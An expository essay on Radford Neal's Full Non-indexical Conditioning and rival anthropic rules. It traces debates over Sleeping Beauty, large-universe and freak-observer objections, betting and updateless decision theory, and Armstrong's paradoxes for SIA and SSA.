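Leong's statement of the evidence has trouble with a variant of the same case. Conitzer considers a halfer who, much like Leong, treats her present waking as a random draw from all her wakings. She gets 1/2 for the two coins. Suppose instead that the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails. She then sees Heads whenever she wakes, so the draw makes no difference and her answer falls to 1/3. Her belief on a Heads day thus depends on what the experimenters would do on a Tails day, although she can see that this isn't one. With enough detail, FNC gives 1/2 in both versions.

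### A hidden sample

Leong had also compared FNC to an old puzzle. A man has two sons, and at least one was born on a Tuesday. What is the chance that both were born on the same day of the week? The usual answer is 1/13, though most people expect 1/7. Neal replied that the question can't be answered without a model of how the information arrived. The chance is 1/13 if someone had set out to report whether either son was born on a Tuesday, and 1/7 if someone had set out to pick one son at random and report his day, whatever it was.

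The LessWrong user dadadarren later turned this kind of puzzle into an objection to FNC. In *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample* (2022), dadadarren argued against treating oneself as a draw from a set of observers. In another post, dadadarren argued that FNC implicitly makes such a draw, though it seems to avoid one.

The argument uses two couples, each with two children. You ask the first couple to bring a boy if they have one, and they do. The chance that both of their children are boys is 1/3. The boy then tells you that he was born on a Wednesday, and the chance stays at 1/3, as it would for any other day. You ask the second couple to bring a boy born on a Wednesday if they have one, and they do. Two children have 196 equally likely combinations of sex and day of birth. Of these, 27 include a boy born on a Wednesday, and 13 of those 27 have two boys, so the chance that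 both of the second couple's children are boys is 13/27. You know that each couple has a boy born on a Wednesday, but the probabilities differ because you learned it in different ways.

According to dadadarren, "Beauty is awake on a cloudy day" favours Tails only if somebody searched for a waking on a cloudy day and found one, whereas Beauty just opened her eyes. He concludes that FNC relies on an assumption, as SSA and SIA do, but doesn't claim that FNC's is worse.

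The formula for Conitzer's coins also gives 13/27 when ε is 1/7. In both cases, taking account of a random detail moves the answer from 1/3 towards 1/2. This corrects a mistake for the coins but would introduce one for the first couple, because Beauty sees both coins, on different days, if both land Heads, whereas a couple with two boys brings only one of them.

Sleeping Beauty seems closer to the coins, because after Tails both wakings take place and nobody chooses between them. Leong and Neal agreed about a case of this kind, in which you meet one of the two sons on Monday and the other on Tuesday, with your memory wiped in between. If the son in front of you says he was born on a Tuesday, they both put the chance that the other son was also born on a Tuesday at 1/7. dadadarren is right that FNC needs some account of how the evidence reaches Beauty, but the first couple looks like a poor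 model of how that happens.

### At least one awakening

In 2023 and 2024 another LessWrong user, Ape in the coat, published a long series defending the answer 1/2. The 2023 post *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* separates the classic problem from an "incubator" version, in which the coin determines how many people are created. Thirders give 1/3 in both, but Ape in the coat argues that Elga's proof fails for the incubator. Neal's analogy between Beauty's wakings and the sailor's children treats these two kinds of problem alike. But FNC doesn't rely on Elga's proof, and it gives 1/3 in both versions.

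*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* (2024) shares much of Van Horn's view of indexicals. Ape in the coat simulates many runs of the experiment and records the coin and the day at each waking. In the resulting list, a Tuesday waking after Tails always comes straight after a Monday one, whereas drawing Elga's three situations at random gives them in no particular order. The post concludes that Monday and Tuesday aren't mutually exclusive, because both can occur in a single run. "This awakening happens on Monday" is therefore ill-defined, while "a Monday awakening happens in this experiment" has probability 1 and the same statement about Tuesday has probability 1/2. Beauty learns only that she wakes at least once. She was certain of that on Sunday, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

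The post doesn't discuss FNC, although the next one in the series links to Van Horn's post. A moment after waking, Beauty also knows that *y* occurs at least once. Like "Beauty wakes at least once", this statement contains no indexicals, but it is much more specific. Ape in the coat insists that she must use all the relevant information she has, and by Van Horn's formula *y* is relevant unless her two days are certain to match.

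## Very large universes and the turn to decision theory

In a large enough universe, someone will have any given piece of evidence whichever hypothesis is true, so FNC no longer provides a way to distinguish between hypotheses. Even a human Beauty would return to a credence of 1/2 in Heads, because a person with her exact waking memories would be certain to exist somewhere whether the coin landed Heads or Tails.

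### When every experience occurs somewhere

Bostrom's misread thermometer is a mild case of this difficulty, known as the problem of freak observers. He argued that in a vast universe, brains in every possible state will form by chance from gas clouds or in the radiation from black holes.

In one of the LessWrong threads about the Doomsday Argument, a commenter used this as an objection to FNC. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 3 kelvin (3K). In an infinite universe where it is really 1K, a tiny minority of observers would still get readings of 3K, and somebody would have exactly our evidence. Somebody would also have exactly our evidence in an infinite universe where the radiation really is 3K, so FNC gives us no reason to think that our own reading is right.

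The effect sets in gradually as the universe grows. Suppose that every reading is correct in the 3K universe, and that one observer in a million wrongly reads 3K in the 1K universe. Let λ be the expected number of people in the 3K universe who have exactly your memories, including the reading. The expected number in the 1K universe is then λ/1,000,000. If observers are independent, the chance that there is at least one such person is 1 − e^(−λ) in the 3K universe and 1 − e^(−λ/1,000,000) in the other. FNC compares these two chances:

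| Expected number of people with your memories in the 3K universe (λ) | Factor by which your reading favours 3K |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 630,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.0 |

The commenter also complained that FNC will make you almost sure you live in an infinite universe, unless you give such universes a prior probability of zero. Neal suggests that a person's memories contain something like 10¹¹ bits, so a modest universe has only a minute chance of producing anyone with exactly your memories, while an infinite one is certain to. Ordinary scientific doubt is far too weak to offset a factor of this size, though another reader thought astronomy already counted against an infinite universe. A commenter under *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* said that people who followed FNC would almost instantly conclude that the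 universe is an infinite soup of random noise in which brains occasionally form, and that nothing they saw afterwards could change their minds.

Neal excludes very large universes by limiting FNC to universes in which a second person with your memories is unlikely. The observable universe is far too small to make such a duplicate likely. He defends the restriction on methodological grounds, because extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere.

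Neal is also cautious about the Presumptuous Philosopher, Bostrom's main objection to SIA. In this thought experiment, theory A predicts ten trillion intelligent species and theory B predicts only ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without waiting for an experiment, that A is a trillion times more likely. Neal thinks the philosopher is right if the universe is the same size under both theories and A only has species packed more densely, but that nobody can draw a clear conclusion if A's universe is larger.

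The critic with the 1K universe noticed a troubling implication of accepting the first case. If FNC favours a universe crowded with civilisations, and none of them has reached us, then almost none can ever spread beyond its own star. He put a civilisation's chance of spreading below one in 10¹², which suggests that something usually stops them. Worse, FNC might favour the hypothesis that civilisations have spread everywhere and are deceiving us about it. Another reader answered that we may already have passed whatever stops civilisations, for instance if life rarely begins at all. Neal draws a somewhat pessimistic conclusion about humanity's prospects, but he says that it is milder than the Doomsday Argument's and rests on the observed absence of extraterrestrials.

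Dacyn raised the large-universe problem again in June 2018, in a comment on *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, using Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form through random fluctuations. If they supply every possible experience, then "someone has this experience" is necessarily true, so nobody can learn anything from it. Neal conceded that he didn't know how to fix this. But he couldn't see why the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a local problem about one sleeper and one coin, should depend on whether the universe is very large or infinite, and he expected any fix not to change that answer. He compared this to the position of physicists in 1850, who probably knew that light posed some puzzles for Newtonian physics but were right to think that solving them wouldn't change the calculation of when a bridge collapses.

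At least one repair supports him. It would replace the chance that someone has your memories with the expected number of people who have them. The 3K reading would then favour 3K by a factor of a million in a finite universe of any size, and a human Beauty would still answer 1/3. But this amounts to using SIA and SSA together, and it gives 1/3 even to an AI Beauty whose two days are identical, for whom FNC gives 1/2. Neal is probably right about the human Beauty, but the repaired rule may no longer be FNC.

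### Bets and the days they cover

Van Horn's different approach to large universes grew out of an argument about betting. Suppose the experimenters offer Beauty a bet at every waking. She wins $2 if the coin landed Tails and loses $3 if it landed Heads. On Sunday she can see that she should accept each time, because Tails will bring her $4 over two days and Heads will cost her $3, for an average gain of $0.50 per experiment.

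A thirder who treats each waking separately expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about $0.33, and accepts the bet. A halfer who does the same expects to lose $0.50 and refuses. Neal objects that she is overriding her Sunday plan without having learned anything that would justify it. The halfer can answer that after Tails she will make the same choice on both days, so accepting wins her $4 in that case, not $2. Her expected gain is then $0.50, and she accepts too.

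In *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, Van Horn called arguments from decision theory a red herring, because probability theory can be developed without mentioning decisions, whereas decision theory needs probabilities. He concluded that if the right probability leads to a bad bet, the decision rule is at fault.

Neal was less dismissive and offered a bet of his own. Beauty sends her brother a message advising him how to bet, and he receives it only after Tuesday. If she sends two messages, the second replaces the first. He can take a bet that wins $90 on Heads and loses $100 on Tails, or the same bet with the sides reversed. Both bets lose money on average, so she should advise against them. A thirder does, because she ignores the case of Tails and Monday, in which her message will never arrive, and the two cases left are equally likely. A halfer who gives 1/4 to each Tails day is left with Heads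 twice as likely as Tails, so she tells her brother to bet on Heads. One commenter replied that halfers needn't split their half between the days. Since Monday and Tuesday both happen after Tails, each can keep the full 1/2, and Heads and Tails are still equally likely when she ignores Monday.

In the second post, Van Horn worked out how the payoffs should depend on the overlap probability q. Any decision rule turns the information Beauty has into an action. If she has the same experience on both days, the rule must produce the same action on both, and after Tails she wins twice. If her experiences differ, the rule could in principle produce different actions, so today's choice covers today's bet only. When q is 1/2, his calculation gives:

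| What happened | Probability, given her experience | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/(3 − q) = 2/5 | −$3 |
| Tails, and the experience occurs on one day only | 2(1 − q)/(3 − q) = 2/5 | $2 |
| Tails, and the experience occurs on both days | q/(3 − q) = 1/5 | $4 |

Her expected gain is −1.20 + 0.80 + 0.80, or $0.40, so she accepts, as she should. If she had counted only $2 in the last row, her expected gain would have been zero. For any q, the expected gain is the Sunday figure multiplied by 2/(3 − q). This factor is always positive, so Beauty accepts the bets she would have wanted on Sunday and refuses the rest.

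This answers the charge that FNC must cost Beauty money, but only if she decides for exact duplicates of her present waking and for no others. A commenter noticed the problem that arises otherwise. Van Horn had cited functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. A human Beauty surely runs much the same procedure whether or not her nose itches. Suppose she has already lowered the probability of Heads to 1/3, and then also counts the payoffs from both wakings after Tails. She will accept a bet at each waking that wins $1 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads, since 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 is positive. The bet loses her $0.50 per experiment on average, because she has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. The commenter then independently reached Van Horn's solution, but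 it requires Beauty to treat her choices on two slightly different days as independent when she knows that they will almost certainly agree.

Van Horn applied the same weighting to large universes. In the example, N experimenters are scattered through space, each trying to decide between hypotheses A and B. One of them has collected data d and has other memories y. If N is large enough, someone with both d and y almost certainly exists under either hypothesis, so d hardly changes this experimenter's probabilities for A and B. But the experimenter can weight the payoffs by how many others have the same d and y and will therefore choose the same way. If A makes d a million times as likely as B does, the choice applies to a million times as many people under A as under B. The best choice then doesn't depend on N, and the experimenter can act as if there were nobody else.

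A follower of FNC in a huge universe could keep believing that 1K and 3K are equally likely and still bet on 3K at long odds. Neal found this interesting but noted that it needs what he called a non-indexical morality, one that cares about people almost exactly like you without favouring you in particular. He thought it odd for morality to have anything to do with probability, "but maybe it does". Dacyn had already granted that one could get the decisions right this way, but objected that it throws out the concept of probability. Van Horn's experimenters do seem to make no use of their probabilities.

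### Choosing without updating

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer, has argued that the next step after FNC is not to update at all. FNC already discards the information that the evidence is *yours*, and in Van Horn's large universe the rest of the update has no effect. Dai's proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), discards the rest too. *UDT corresponds to something more mysterious* summarizes UDT as the view that, instead of updating, an agent should treat itself as a function from observations to actions and choose the function that does best over all possible worlds.

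An agent who never updates can still respond to evidence. In the background radiation case, one policy is "bet on 3K if the instrument reads 3K". It wins for nearly everyone in the 3K universe and loses for one person in a million in the other universe. If the two universes have equal prior weight, this is an excellent policy, even though the agent never raises the probability of 3K. Dai's short description of UDT is that you commit to the best strategy and then carry it out, and that strategy may be to bet as though you had updated.

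Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) makes explicit that how good a policy is depends on how one adds up its results for different people. Armstrong (2011) argues that for identical agents, a few principles settle every variant of Sleeping Beauty once the decision is fully specified. ADT extends this approach to agents who differ, relying on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how one's own decision is connected with other agents' decisions. He claims only that agents who follow ADT make certain gains, not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

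We can return to the $2 and $3 bet and treat each waking as a copy of Beauty, without assigning a probability to her being any particular copy. The coin is fair, and all the copies will choose alike. If they care about their total winnings, accepting gains $4 after Tails and loses $3 after Heads, for an average gain of $0.50, so they accept. If they care about average winnings per copy, accepting gains only $2 after Tails, for an average loss of $0.50, so they refuse. Copies who care about the total bet like thirders and those who care about the average bet like halfers, although both assign the same probability to Heads. The total is clearly what matters to the ordinary Beauty, since she keeps the winnings from every waking.

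Dai has said that UDT generally converts anthropic problems into ethical ones. A commenter on one of his posts thought this mostly avoided the problems, because someone who lived through many experiments in which observers split would see some stable frequency of outcomes, which ethics can't be used to predict. UDT also has difficulty with selfishness. A UDT agent may value some copies more than others, but the weights must stay fixed whatever it observes, whereas humans seem to care specially about whoever they currently are. Dai regards this as a large open problem. Armstrong thinks ordinary selfishness is incoherent. He argues that if a machine duplicates you and destroys one copy, you will care about whichever copy survives, because the process amounts to transport. If both survive, it would then be strange for you not to care about both, or for them not to care about each other.

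*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues against this turn to decision theory. EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. The post treats a rule such as SIA or SSA as an account of belief, describing how likely a world is given the indexical evidence "I observe this". On that view, the Doomsday Argument answers the question of how long humanity will last, which remains a question even if nobody has a bet to place.

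### Paradoxes for the other rules

Armstrong preferred to focus on decisions because he thought every rule for anthropic probabilities was broken. He had reinvented FNC and posted about it before Dai reminded him that it already existed. On June 19, 2018, the day Leong's rebuttal appeared, Armstrong published *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*. There he objected to FNC's predictable drift, which he set out at length in 2019, and also argued against each of the rival rules.

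He argues against SIA with a thought experiment that starts with one copy of you and a coin toss. If the coin lands Tails, the experimenters duplicate you at once and put the duplicate in a separate room. If it lands Heads, they wait a minute and then do the same. During that minute there are two copies after Tails and one after Heads, so SIA gives odds of 2:1 for Tails. After the minute there are two copies either way, and the odds return to 1:1. You know in advance that the odds will change this way, and the coin lands before any duplication.

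SSA does worse when you can affect how many copies of you are created. Suppose Heads creates one copy of you and Tails creates a thousand, and you know that you are the last one created so far. You were certain to be in that position under Heads and had a one in a thousand chance of it under Tails, so SSA gives odds of 1,000:1 for Heads. Now suppose you can pull a lever that does nothing if the coin landed Tails, but if it landed Heads, will later create enough copies to bring the total to a million. If you pull it, your chance of being the first copy under Heads is one in a million, so the odds become 1,000:1 for Tails. Pulling the lever now therefore seems to change how the coin probably landed in the past.

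Several commenters defended SIA. One argued that you lose information during the minute, because at the end you no longer know that you aren't a duplicate, and that a change of probability is harmless when it follows a predictable loss of information. Armstrong replied that the later copies remember everything the earlier person knew, so they can put themselves in that person's position. The answer was that they can't, because each has to allow that it might never have had an earlier self and might only be a copy of someone who did.

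The same commenter gave an example of a foreseeable shift in belief that nobody objects to. If the experimenters will kill you on Heads and spare you on Tails, and you find yourself alive, you should be certain of Tails, even though every survivor could have predicted that certainty. More generally, if Heads leaves X copies of you and Tails leaves Y, the probability of Heads under SIA is X/(X + Y), which is obviously right when either number is zero.

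Another reader proposed a version without the coin. Two apartments each contain a copy of you, and you think you are equally likely to be in either. In a minute, a new copy will appear in the first apartment, in a room just like yours. He said you should then think you are more likely to be in the first apartment, even though nothing you can see has changed.

This seems the best of the replies, because it attributes the change to a new uncertainty about which copy one is. It doesn't defend FNC against Armstrong's example of copies who watch random bits, since no new copies appear there.

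SSA's defenders mostly accepted the odd consequence but denied that it was serious. One said that people who already favour unorthodox decision theories have heard worse accusations than "violating causality". Whether you stretch your arm in ten minutes depends on the present state of the world, so by choosing to stretch it you learn something about the past, and in that sense change its probability. Another commenter tried to avoid the consequence by choosing a reference class that contains only the copies created at the beginning. The later copies then don't count, and pulling the lever changes nothing. This works, but it makes the answer depend on the choice of reference class, which was Neal's original objection to SSA.

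Armstrong was not persuaded. He wrote that someone who believes the odds are 2:1 but *knows* that in a minute they will believe 1:1 has no coherent system of beliefs, and may as well ask whether to force their later self to keep to 2:1.

### Several questions about proportions

Within seven months he had partly changed his mind. On January 14, 2019, the day he published his post on FNC's inconsistency, he also published *Anthropic probabilities*, in which he argued that such probabilities do exist and that the confusion comes from people using one phrase for several questions.

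He returns to the universe with either one copy of you or many, whose copies watch random bits, and now recreates it over and over so that one can count. With a thousand copies in the large universe, the formulas in *Anthropic probabilities* give these long-run answers:

| Question | Answer | Rule that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| What proportion of the versions of me are in a large universe? | 1,000/1,001 | SIA |
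| What proportion of universes with a version of me are large? | 1/2 | SSA |
| What proportion of universes with an exact copy of me are large? | From 1/2 to almost 1,000/1,001, depending on the bits seen so far | FNC |

This supplies the frequency that FNC seemed to lack, but the question changes with each new bit. "An exact copy of me" picks out a smaller set of universes after the next bit than before it, so the predictable drift comes from asking a different question each time. SIA's question has a similar fault when the number of copies changes, as in the delayed duplication, and SSA's depends on who counts as a version of you.

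Armstrong still thought decision theory had the advantage, because a fully stated decision determines which question matters. Someone who cares about the average needs to know what kind of universe they are in, and someone who cares about the total needs to know where most of the copies are. He wrote that the question FNC addresses is often the wrong one for either purpose. Copies who differ from you may still cooperate with you, while an exact copy may have entirely opposed interests. One commenter disagreed that there was any choice to make, arguing that physics allows copying, so tiny anthropic events must be happening to everyone all the time. On this view, a clever enough person could settle the dispute between SSA and SIA by examining their own memories. Another commenter asked what such events could possibly carry enough weight to notice.

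In May 2021 Armstrong described FNC more precisely, arguing that it is SSA with the reference class narrowed to observers who have had the same subjective experiences as you. Every new observation removes people from that class, and SSA's answers depend on the class. FNC therefore starts from SSA's answer when all the copies are identical and moves towards SIA's as their experiences diverge.

Neal had recommended his rule partly because it needs no reference class. He could fairly answer that nobody chooses this reference class, since a person's memories determine it without any judgement about apes or extinct hominids. Armstrong thinks this dependence on memories also makes it unstable. In a later summary of his advice, Armstrong recommended SIA, meaning an ordinary Bayesian update on the fact that you exist, for everyday questions that involve no exact copies. Neal designed FNC for such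 questions, and the two rules agree almost exactly on them.
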